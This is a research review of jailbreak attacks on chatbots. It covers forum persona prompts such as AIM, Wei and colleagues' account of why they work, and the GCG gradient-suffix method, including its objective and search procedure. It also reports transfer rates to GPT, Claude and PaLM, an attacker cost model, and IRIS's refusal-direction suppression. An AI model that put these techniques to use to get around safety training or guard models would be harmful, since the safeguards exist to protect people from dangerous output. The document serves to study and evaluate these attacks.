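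Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. To find out how long jailbreaks kept working, the researchers ran the same test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November 6 version.

OpenAI had not announced what it had changed. The new version refused even to add one and one when the sum was placed inside one of the blocked prompts, so Shen and colleagues concluded that a safeguard was reacting to the jailbreak text and not to the question. Small changes to the text were enough to get past it. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. Having another model reword the prompt, or translating it into Chinese and back, also helped. On average, it took fewer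 than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt. Three prompts from the small groups still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

Separate filters did not do much better at the time. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks a model's answers, lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and two other filters lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. The moderation tool lowered the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 points, though.

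These tests ended in November 2023 and covered models that have since been replaced, so the percentages don't apply to current products. But for about eight months in 2023, a copied prompt could work almost every time on the most popular chatbot in the world. After OpenAI blocked most of the known prompts, a patient user could still repair them by hand.

### Why a persuasive paragraph was enough

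These prompts are examples of what Wei and colleagues call "competing objectives." During training, developers penalize a model for refusing harmless instructions, and a command to play a character or avoid certain words looks harmless. In one test, Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer without apologies, disclaimers or the usual words of refusal, and it gave forbidden answers to 8 of 32 harmful requests. When they reversed the rules and invited it to consider apologizing, it gave none.

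The popular prompts combine several such techniques. AIM, one of the top-voted jailbreaks on Jailbreak Chat in April 2023, uses a ruthless character, detailed instructions and a fixed opening for the answer. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 75% of the 32 requests, compared with 3% without a jailbreak. It reached 86% on a second set of 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks.

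Plain language can also exploit the second weakness Wei and colleagues identified, safety training that doesn't cover all of the model's abilities. Asking GPT-4 for a Wikipedia article on the forbidden subject, which takes no technical knowledge, worked for 38% of their requests, slightly more than the 34% that worked when encoded in Base64.

Anthropic's Claude v1.3 is the main counterexample from that spring. AIM and nearly all the other role-play prompts failed on every request, so a user who knew only the forum personas would have got almost nowhere. Wei and colleagues write that all the role-play prompts scored 0%, but their results list 9% for one. They point to evidence that Anthropic had trained the model specifically against harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless question when it came inside one of these personas, much as GPT-3.5 would later refuse to add one and one. Other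 attacks still worked. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks tested got a forbidden answer from Claude, but the strongest attacks combined several techniques with Base64.

Wei and colleagues offered the two weaknesses as hypotheses. They could not see inside GPT-4 or Claude and had only indirect confirmation from the prompts that worked. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called their account a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for particular failures were poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* has since tested for the second weakness by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination.

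If the account is right, it also explains who could write jailbreaks. Chatbots are built to follow requests in ordinary language, and a jailbreak persona is one such request. The writer has to invent a situation, anticipate objections and insist, but doesn't need model weights, code or a budget. Each failed attempt produces a written refusal that hints at what to change next. Researchers soon began to study this as a craft. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) examined how 92 people with different backgrounds wrote jailbreaks, then introduced a prototype that generates such prompts automatically.

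Other automated methods built on the forum texts. Besides AutoDAN and LAA, Chu and colleagues list GPTFuzz, which makes random changes to existing jailbreaks, and MasterKey, which trains a language model on successful ones so that it can repair those that have stopped working. However, they found that prompts derived from the same well-known texts resemble one another, and that even lightweight detection models caught those from AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and LAA.

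## Mid-2023: gradient search produces jailbreaks automatically

While users were trading personas on Reddit and Discord, specialists in adversarial examples asked whether their own methods would work on chatbots. One of them was Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher who had helped break the image-classifier defenses in 2018. His slides for a talk on *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, 2023) raised the objection that people had already jailbroken these models, and he replied that the science and the adversary were missing. He and his colleagues regarded the forum jailbreaks as anecdotes, which were hard to study scientifically.

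### Text attacks fail and image attacks succeed

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether existing search algorithms could make a chatbot produce toxic language (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). They took harmless conversations from a public dataset and used two algorithms, ARCA and GBDA, to choose 30 tokens to add to the user's message. Both algorithms needed white-box access. An attack succeeded if the reply contained a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens.

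| Model | ARCA, tokens before the user's question | ARCA, tokens after the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat or safety training) | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA (no safety training) | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna (some safety training) | 6% | 8% |

GBDA did worse in every case and never got above 1% on Vicuna. These figures overstate success because a program only checked whether the phrase appeared. It would have counted as a success one response in which Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was kidding and offered to help.

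Vicuna might have resisted because its training had made it robust, or the algorithms might have been too weak to find attacks that existed. To find out which, the researchers built a test with known solutions. They picked pieces of text after which GPT-2 almost always produces the same next word, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They found the solutions by trying up to a million short contexts in front of each piece until one made GPT-2 produce something it would otherwise produce about one time in a million. ARCA found a solution in 11.1% of the cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens as necessary. GBDA's rates were 3.1% and 9.5%.

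The researchers ran this test only on GPT-2, because brute force takes too much computation on larger models. The test shows that the algorithms often miss solutions, but not that any existed for Vicuna. For that evidence, Carlini and colleagues turned to models that accept pictures as well as text. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels with the standard gradient method from image classification. Within 500 steps, they could make all three open systems they attacked produce any toxic phrase they chose, with a 100% success rate.

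These systems convert a picture into lists of numbers and pass them to the language model in the same form as words. The experiment therefore showed that some inputs make the language model misbehave, though those inputs may not correspond to any text. From this and the GPT-2 test, the researchers conjectured that a better search algorithm might find harmful text inputs too.

Carlini and colleagues described two realistic attackers. One is a user who wants forbidden content, and the other is an outsider who plants instructions in material that a model will read for somebody else, which is called prompt injection. They wrote that they mostly had no particular practical adversary in mind and were measuring the models' worst-case behavior, but added that their attacks were likely to be practical for both kinds of attacker. Their stated goal was to improve the evaluation of defenses. The conjecture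 concerned what models could be made to do and left open which method a criminal would choose.

### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

The better algorithm, GCG, appeared about a month later in a paper by Zou and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety. The paper's current version also lists Carlini and Nasr as authors.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so GCG can't change a word slightly the way an attack on an image can make a pixel one percent brighter. Testing every possible single-token swap is also impractical. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows 640,000 swaps, and the attacker would have to run the model once to test each of them.

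Earlier researchers had tried to get around this by optimizing the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens, which can change smoothly. In his December 2023 talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-wrote the GCG paper, explained why this fails (Kolter, 2023). The search finds excellent numbers, he said, but practically none of them correspond to a real token, and a public chatbot accepts only text.

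GCG works with real tokens throughout. It looks for the suffix that makes a compliant opening most probable, which means minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{compliant opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

The target opening agrees to help and repeats the request. If the objective covered only the first word, the search could produce a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and tell a joke, because that reply would begin just as agreeably. Zou and colleagues did not need to specify the rest of the answer, since a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

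At each step, GCG uses the gradient of this loss to estimate how much it would help to swap each token in the suffix for any other token in the vocabulary. The estimate is poor because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas a swap replaces a whole token. GCG therefore uses it only to shortlist promising swaps. It then tests a random sample of these separately by running the model on each modified prompt, keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process from there.

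AutoPrompt, a 2020 algorithm, worked in nearly the same way, but it chose a position first and compared swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix. Zou and colleagues called this change seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it helped.

To make one suffix work on many requests, the search added up the losses for 25 requests, bringing in each new request only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. To make the suffix work on many models, the search also added up the losses across several models.

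### What the search achieved

The first results concern models whose weights the researchers had.

| Test | Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | Vicuna-7B, GCG | Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate suffix for each request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

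The 88% success rate for Llama-2 in the paper's summary covers only the 25 requests used in the search. The rate on other requests was 84%. The researchers counted any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out a request as a success, whether or not its instructions would have worked.

GCG's 98% success rate on Vicuna is not directly comparable with ARCA's 8% a month earlier because the tasks were different. Carlini and colleagues required a particular toxic phrase, while Zou and colleagues accepted any compliant answer. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna with that easier goal. GCG's advantage appeared on Llama-2, where the same goal was much harder to reach.

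According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team hadn't planned to attack commercial chatbots. Zifan Wang suggested trying a suffix from the open models on ChatGPT, and to the team's surprise it worked. For the paper, the team tested the idea with 388 requests.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
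|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request and a plain instruction to open with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A suffix built on Vicuna (the better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| A suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
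| Four suffixes, tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The high rates usually quoted appear only in the last row. For Claude 2, the rate in that row amounts to eight requests out of 388. The PaLM 2 rates are also inflated, because the researchers drew eight answers per request from that model and counted a success if any was harmful. Joining three suffixes helped on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the message and asked what the user meant.

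The paper's text gives higher figures than its table for two models, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The security expert Bruce Schneier repeated the higher figures in a widely read blog post, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023). The table is the safer source because it shows how the researchers obtained each number.

Nobody knew why the suffixes transferred. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and Carlini called it an unintended surrogate for ChatGPT in his slides. This would explain why the attack did best on GPT-3.5 and worst on Claude 2, since none of the source models had been trained on Claude's conversations. Kolter thought Vicuna's training could not explain the attack's successes on other companies' models. He considered it more likely that all these models had learned the same odd patterns from similar internet text, but he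 called every explanation a hypothesis.

### Where a person did better than the search

Even with the finished suffixes, some requests still failed on GPT-3.5, usually those that asked for extreme harm. One of the researchers, who could read the model's replies, spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each request and got nearly all of them answered. Often it was enough to ask for a different kind of text. The researcher seems to have left the suffix in place, and the paper reports no trial of the new wording without it, so it is unclear how much the suffix still contributed.

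Claude 2 also required manual work. The paper shows a harmful answer from Claude 2 beside answers from ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. To get Claude's answer, the researchers first played a word game with the chatbot that replaced the key terms of the request, then sent the request with a suffix. The game also seemed to get the message past a filter in Claude's chat window. Zou and colleagues thought an algorithm could learn to do this too, but they hadn't built one.

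By December, Anthropic had made Claude 1 more resistant too, and Kolter said his team could break it again with some manual engineering. "Optimization should be strictly better than manual engineering," he said, so he concluded that his team was not yet optimizing well enough. In principle he was right, since an ideal search over all possible texts would find every prompt a person could write. But GCG changes one token at a time, on a different model from the one under attack, to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. A person writing prompts by hand could work on the real target and see what it refused.

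Running the search too long also made the suffixes transfer less well. As GCG ran on Vicuna and Guanaco, its loss fell quickly and then leveled off, while success on closed models rose during the first half of the run and declined during the second. The researchers saw signs of overfitting, with the suffix adapting to peculiarities of the source models that other models didn't share. An attacker who watches only the loss would therefore search too long, and can find the best stopping point only by testing suffixes on the target.

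Several suffixes the search produced contained a readable instruction to write the opposite afterward, a trick people on the forums had already found by hand. Kolter took this overlap as a hopeful sign that there might be fewer effective attacks than it seemed.

### What the researchers claimed and what others heard

Zou and colleagues wrote on the project's website that it was "unclear whether such behavior can ever be fully patched by LLM providers". They noted that ten years of work had not solved a similar problem in image classifiers.

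The press coverage was more alarming. In the *New York Times*, Metz (2023) reported that anyone could now get around the leading chatbots' safety measures and produce nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, told him the paper was "a game changer". The headline of WIRED's *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* added that no one knew how to stop it. In *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, the Center for AI Safety, one of the institutions behind the paper, called existing safety controls almost useless against the attack. Schneier doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against it.

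The strings were easy to try. Willison (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that he pasted a published one into ChatGPT on the day the news broke and it worked as described. Individual strings were also easy to block. Kolter believed that the companies had done little more than add a rule against the exact string that appeared in the newspaper. When he demonstrated another suffix live in December, he warned the audience that it worked on GPT-3.5 about half the time, but it worked on the first try. He also said that the attacks had stopped working for a while around October, when ChatGPT would start an answer and then withdraw it. He guessed that OpenAI had tried a moderation model and removed it because it got in the way of ordinary users, though he couldn't confirm this.

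A reader commenting under Schneier's post was surprised that chatbots didn't simply reject "abject garbage". Researchers soon proposed filters based on that idea.

This coverage makes it easy to conflate three claims that need different evidence: automated attacks exist, developers will struggle to remove them, and attackers will use them.

Zou and colleagues demonstrated that the attacks exist, including against commercial products, although the rates varied enormously between models.

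They were more tentative about whether developers could remove them. The evidence was mostly an analogy with image classifiers, where, Kolter said, the known defenses make a model so much worse that no one is willing to use them. But the paper also reported that newer models resisted better than older ones. Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's relationship to ChatGPT exaggerated this trend, and proposed testing it with an open model trained on Claude's answers. Co-author Matt Fredrikson told Carnegie Mellon's press office that there was no convincing way to stop the attack "right now", which left open the possibility of a later defense.

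The researchers did not predict that attackers would switch to computed suffixes, but they did remark that automated attacks, which they described as faster and more effective than manual ones, might make many existing safety methods insufficient. The paper didn't test its method's speed or effectiveness against human-written jailbreaks. The researchers also acknowledged that people tricking models by hand were the main form of attack. They justified publishing their method partly by arguing that manual jailbreaks were already widespread, so releasing another kind would add little harm for the time being.

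Both senior researchers also played down chatbot misuse. Fredrikson said the direct harm might not be especially severe and was more worried about systems that act without human supervision. Kolter said a chatbot's dubious tutorial on stealing a car was "just not that big a deal". He was concerned about prompt injection and about models that guard other models. When Meta released Llama Guard, a model that labels messages safe or unsafe, his team ran the search on it the same day and found strings that made it label anything safe. Against a guard model, a string that works reliably on every message could be more useful than a clever conversation. But Kolter noted that even there, contestants in an online game were already doing well by hand.

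Some of the confusion comes from the word "practical". The abstract for Carlini's lecture *Making Adversarial ML Practical* counts the transferable attacks on ChatGPT and PaLM among four practical attacks. It contrasts these with attacks that succeed only in academic experiments, so "practical" there means that the attack works on a product people use. For someone trying to misuse a model, whether an attack is practical also depends on what other methods are available.

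The paper's clearest influence was on other researchers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a page on the website of the security company Gray Swan, Zou, Wang and colleagues credit it with a "gold rush" of work on jailbreaks and defenses. They also call GCG the first automated jailbreaking method, which is an overstatement given AutoPrompt's 98% success rate on Vicuna. In the paper, they claim only the first reliable transfer, to their knowledge, of automatically generated universal jailbreaks.

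In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) warned that language models could not be tested the way image classifiers were. For image classifiers, he said, gradient descent was essentially the only way to find attacks, and he could judge a new defense in two days. He knew of no equivalent for language models and expected the testing to come down to "a bunch of humans trying their best".

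## What an optimized suffix costs and how often it works on closed models

One explanation for why optimized suffixes stayed rare outside research is cost. GCG needs a graphics processor (GPU) and hours of computation, while a role-play prompt needs neither. On average, an attacker pays this much for each harmful answer:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{F}{N} + \frac{q+h}{p}$$

*F* is the cost of finding the attack, in computing and labor, and *N* is the number of successful uses before the attack stops working. Each attempt costs *q*, the fee for the query, plus *h*, the value of the person's time. *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the attacker needs an average of 1/*p* attempts per success.

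*The Trojan Example* (2025) puts the cost of a query to OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $0.0036, based on prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Long prompts add little. Chu and colleagues, whose benchmark was later renamed JailbreakRadar, found that popular human-written jailbreaks averaged 677 tokens, compared with 15 for the bare question. At GPT-4o's price, the extra text costs less than a fifth of a cent. The person's time costs far more. If an attempt takes 30 seconds, the limit that Zou and colleagues set for rewording a failed request, and an hour is worth $20, then the time cost per attempt, *h*, is about 17 cents.

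The illustrative amounts in the next table assume that a rented GPU costs $2 an hour and that a new suffix takes 25 GPU hours and ten hours of work, which makes *F* $250. They also assume that a new persona prompt takes one hour of work, about as long as the inventor of DAN spent on the first version.

| Illustrative case | *F* | *N* | *p* | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona copied from a forum | $0 | any | 50% | $0.34 |
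| New persona | $20 | 100 | 50% | $0.54 |
| New suffix, used 100 times | $250 | 100 | 50% | $2.84 |
| New suffix, used 10,000 times | $250 | 10,000 | 50% | $0.37 |
| Copied suffix that works as well as the persona | $0 | any | 50% | $0.34 |
| Copied suffix that rarely works | $0 | any | 2% | $8.50 |

The cost of the search matters much only to an attacker who computes a suffix and uses it a few times. A low success rate raises the cost per success for everyone, including people who copied the suffix for free. For an attacker who sends messages with a script, *h* is almost zero, so even at a 2% success rate each success costs only about 18 cents. But that attacker sends an average of 50 messages per success, and the provider can see all of them.

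The formula leaves out the risk of getting caught. If each attempt carried a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing an account worth $20, that risk would add an expected 20 cents per attempt, more than the fee and the person's time together. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) proposes a score that accounts for this risk by subtracting up to a fifth from each success, depending on how many times the attack called the target model. On three small open models, the penalty lowered GCG's success rate by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points but did not change the score of a persuasive prompt that needs only one call. These reductions reflect the penalty Menon and Cheng chose, because they did not test any monitoring system.

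Their score also counts GCG's search steps as calls that a provider could notice. That doesn't fit a transfer attack, where the search runs on the attacker's own computer and the provider sees only the finished message. In this respect the suffix has an advantage over a persona rewritten in ChatGPT's window, where OpenAI can see every failed draft.

### Counting the computation

At each step of the 2023 search, GCG tested 512 candidate suffixes by running the model on each of them, and Zou and colleagues ran it for 500 steps. For one request on one model, that makes

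$$512 \times 500 = 256{,}000 \text{ evaluations}$$

The suffixes meant for commercial chatbots had to work on 25 requests and on two Vicuna models:

$$256{,}000 \times 25 \times 2 = 12.8 \text{ million evaluations}$$

This is an upper limit because the search added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. Including the two Guanaco models raises the limit to 25.6 million. Gradients add little because GCG computes them only once per step for each request and model.

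Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use a rule of thumb that converts evaluations into arithmetic operations:

$$C \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

A model with seven billion parameters performs about 1.4 trillion operations to read 100 tokens, so the 256,000 evaluations take about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The same model would need about as many to write 100,000 answers of 250 tokens each. That is a lot of computation for one jailbreak, but a single modern GPU can easily do it.

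Measured times suggest the same. Chu and colleagues timed ten automated methods on 160 forbidden questions, and GCG was the slowest.

| Method | Average time for 160 questions |
|---|---|
| GCG | 2,162 minutes |
| TAP (a language model writes and prunes prompts) | 772 minutes |
| PAIR | 701 minutes |
| AutoDAN | 699 minutes |
| LAA | 513 minutes |
| GPTFuzz | 338 minutes |

GCG took about 36 hours in total, or 13.5 minutes per question. At that pace, 25 requests on two models would take at most about 11 hours, or somewhat longer if one model is larger. This is a rough estimate because hardware and settings differ between studies. Chu and colleagues recommend using their times only for qualitative comparison, since several methods depend on calls to commercial models over the internet, but they still conclude that GCG is inefficient. It is still accessible, though, since Menon and Cheng ran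 it in 2026 with a ready-made software package on one GPU.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with two attacks that need less computation, PAIR and one they call JailBroken. They counted the operations each attack needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests. JailBroken picks at random from eight templates that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023, including a "developer mode" prompt, AIM and Base64 encoding. The figures below are in trillions of operations.

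| Target model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, fully trained | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | never reached half |

GCG cost about two and a half times as much as the templates on the smallest model and more than 17 times as much on the 7-billion-parameter model. GCG runs the target on every candidate suffix, so its cost grows with the target's size. Between these two Qwen2.5 models, the parameter count rises about fourteenfold and GCG's cost rises twentyfold, while the templates' cost rises less than threefold.

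These GCG searches ran for at most ten steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 evaluations, which is 200 times fewer than in 2023. GCG would take more compute with a longer search but would also succeed more often, so the table doesn't show the best it can do. The growth with model size matters little for an attack on a commercial chatbot, because the attacker runs the search on a small open model and then sends the chatbot one short message, however large the chatbot is.

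### A published suffix costs nothing to copy

Chu and colleagues set the time for human-written jailbreaks at zero because anyone can copy them from a website. Anyone can copy a suffix too, so the comparison of 2,162 minutes with zero is between the time to make a suffix and the time to copy a persona. It leaves out the time someone spent writing the persona. Once thousands of people use a prompt, the time spent finding it is negligible per user, whether a person or a GPU did the work.

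This is the best objection to the cost explanation, and for the summer of 2023 it seems to me decisive.

A working string had appeared in the press, and Willison had pasted one into ChatGPT on the day of the news and got the answer. The forums kept trading personas even though this free alternative was available, so computing costs cannot explain their choice. The remaining differences are how long a copied prompt keeps working, who can replace it when it stops, and how often it works.

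Neither kind of prompt lasts, because a provider can block a published suffix by matching its exact string and can train a model against a well-known persona. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks, and results changed sharply on February 16, when OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a newer version. Copied personas and most encodings largely stopped working on GPT-3.5. PAIR was the only method that did not decline, and GPTFuzz and TAP held fairly steady, perhaps because all three write new prompts as they go. Results on GPT-4 changed little over the same period. The test covered only attacks that need no access to a model's weights, which excluded GCG, so it doesn't measure how long suffixes last.

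A blocked prompt is easier to replace when it is in plain language. Shen and colleagues needed fewer than ten rewordings on average to beat a blocked original, and hundreds of accounts were already posting jailbreaks of their own. A blocked suffix cannot be reworded, because no part of it has a meaning to rephrase. Somebody has to choose open models, run a new search on them, and test the results on the chatbot. Ready-made software has made this easier, but it still takes different skills from those of the people on the forums. In the illustrative example, replacing a suffix blocked after 100 successful uses adds $2.50 to the cost of each of the next 100, compared with 20 cents for a new persona.

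### How often suffixes work on models they were not built for

Researchers have measured the success rate more than any other part of the formula, and most of the measurements after 2023 were unfavorable to GCG. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) built three suffixes on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco models from the 2023 paper and tried them on 13 open models. They used Llama Guard to measure how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers.

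Some suffixes carried over to Guanaco and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average increase in attack success was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Those three models had been through preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Vicuna had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Models trained by imitation refused many harmful requests when asked directly, but suffixes for them were quicker to find and worked on more kinds of request. The 2023 searches had therefore run on models that were unusually easy to attack.

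Meade and colleagues built suffixes on preference-trained models, which have stronger training, but none transferred reliably, even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Some failed on the model they were built on. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, three suffixes raised the share of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points. The test should have favored the attack because it used the same 25 requests as the search for the suffixes.

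They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 reported in 2023 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They did not claim to have refuted the 2023 results. They argued that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to well-trained models, though such suffixes might exist. They stopped each search after at most 24 hours, which may have cut short the larger ones, though Zou and colleagues had seen transfer get worse when a search ran too long.

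Chu and colleagues sent prompts built on Vicuna to other models. The table compares GCG and LAA with AIM, a persona anyone could copy, and with the bare questions, many of which covered subjects the models would discuss anyway.

| Target | No attack | AIM | GCG suffix built on Vicuna | LAA prompt built on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 99% | 44% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 62% | 36% | 71% |
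| PaLM 2 | 47% | 88% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 0% | 27% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 0% | 29% | 35% |

On all three commercial models, the transferred suffix worked no better than asking the question plainly, and on PaLM 2 it did much worse. Averaged over seven models, GCG's transfer rate was 34%, and the rate without an attack was 39%. The search for each suffix used one question and one model, so transfer was harder than in the 2023 experiments, which used many questions and several models to encourage it.

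LAA, which adds a computed suffix to a handwritten template, did transfer well to the commercial models. Chu and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer through their meaning more than through particular tokens. Llama 3 and 3.1 never gave a harmful answer to the AIM persona, even on questions they would have answered without it. GCG, which used the weights to compute a suffix directly on each model, reached 51% on Llama 3 and 48% on Llama 3.1.

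GCG works best when an attacker has the model's weights, but that attacker needs it least because they can remove the refusals altogether. Qi and colleagues did this to Llama 2 with six small training updates.

GCG also did poorly in later comparisons on commercial models. *Sugar-Coated Poison* (2025) reports that it succeeded 38% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2% on GPT-4 and 0% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4, PAIR reached 36% and TAP 42%. But 11 of the 12 earlier attacks in that comparison scored 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including attacks with readable prompts, so GCG's 0% there reflects the model's stronger defenses more than a flaw in suffixes. The paper also introduces its own attack, so the researchers had little reason to get the best results from the older ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer on Qwen3-8B, an open model standing in for a closed one, and suffixes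 succeeded on 15% of requests. Their paper gives two different names for the model used to find the suffixes, so it is hard to know how closely the test resembled an attack on a closed model.

#### GCG on newer open models

GCG also looks weaker on some newer open models when it runs on them directly. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on three such models, using GPT-4o to judge the answers to a standard set of harmful requests. It succeeded on 62.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. On GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded more often with harmful programming requests, at 12.3%.

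The researchers attribute the decline to model size, but the three models also come from different companies with different safety training, so size may not be the cause. The search was also small, with 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 evaluations. That is about a thirteenth of the 2023 number, and a full search on the largest model might have done better.

The paper's comparison of scoring methods is more reliable. Counting every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, as many GCG studies do, raised the measured success rate from 62.6% to 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 39.9% to 68.7% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Part of GCG's reputation for high success rates comes from this way of counting.

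#### The suffixes that did transfer

The strongest counterevidence comes from *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers computed 50 GCG suffixes, each for a single request, and tested every suffix on all 50 requests. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, but the best one worked on 88% of all the requests. Fewer than one in ten suffixes were this general.

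Luck explains part of the difference between the studies, since restarting GCG with different random seeds gave widely varying results. Meade and colleagues averaged three suffixes per combination, so they would usually have missed a rare good one. An attacker needs only the best suffix, and finding it means running 50 searches and checking 2,500 answers. Checking those answers on the commercial model would cost about $9 at GPT-4o's prices.

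Huang and colleagues then changed what the search tries to achieve. Earlier research had found that the internal activity of a safety-trained model has a "refusal direction", a pattern that is strong when the model is about to refuse. They calculated it from the difference between the model's average activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Their method, IRIS, looks for a suffix that minimizes

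$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix}) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat{r} \cdot h)^2$$

The first term is GCG's objective with a different target answer *y*. IRIS replaces GCG's fixed, agreeable opening with what the model writes when the researchers switch off its refusal direction. In the second term, *r̂* is the refusal direction and each *h* is the model's activity at one point in its layers, so the term is large when that activity points toward refusal. *β* sets the balance between the two terms, and 0.75 worked best. On Llama 3, with access to the weights, IRIS raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 58%.

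The researchers built suffixes using only Llama 3, then tested the best one on OpenAI's models with 50 requests not used in the search. They also combined IRIS with AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts.

| Attack built on Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| IRIS with GCG | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
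| IRIS with AutoDAN | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

The IRIS version of AutoDAN also reached a success rate of 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. These results show that attacks computed on an open model can transfer to leading commercial ones. On HarmBench, a different set of requests, the same suffix worked 56% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on GPT-4, so its success depended partly on the kind of request.

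Huang and colleagues point out that the most successful version of IRIS needs a handwritten prompt to start from. That version combines IRIS with AutoDAN, which already succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4o without IRIS, compared with 2% for plain GCG. The fully automatic version, which combines IRIS with GCG, reached 22%. IRIS added 20 percentage points to each method, so the AutoDAN combination ended higher only because AutoDAN had started higher.

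With 50 attempts per request, each using a different suffix, plain GCG's success rate rose from 20% to 70% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed at 2% on GPT-4o. The cost formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, but on GPT-4o the same requests kept failing. Getting a particular answer from GPT-4o with GCG therefore cost far more than the $8.50 in the illustrative table, and most requests still failed after all 50 attempts.

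The newest commercial models in these tests date from around early 2025, so none of the studies measures transfer to models released in 2026.

### Whether the answer is any use

A jailbroken model may give a wrong answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's accuracy falls after different attacks. Instructions for building a weapon are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or math questions, then broke the refusals with eight attacks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training. They reworded school math problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, which made the model refuse about 93% of them, and compared its answers after a jailbreak with its answers to the same kind of problem about unicorns and magic potions.

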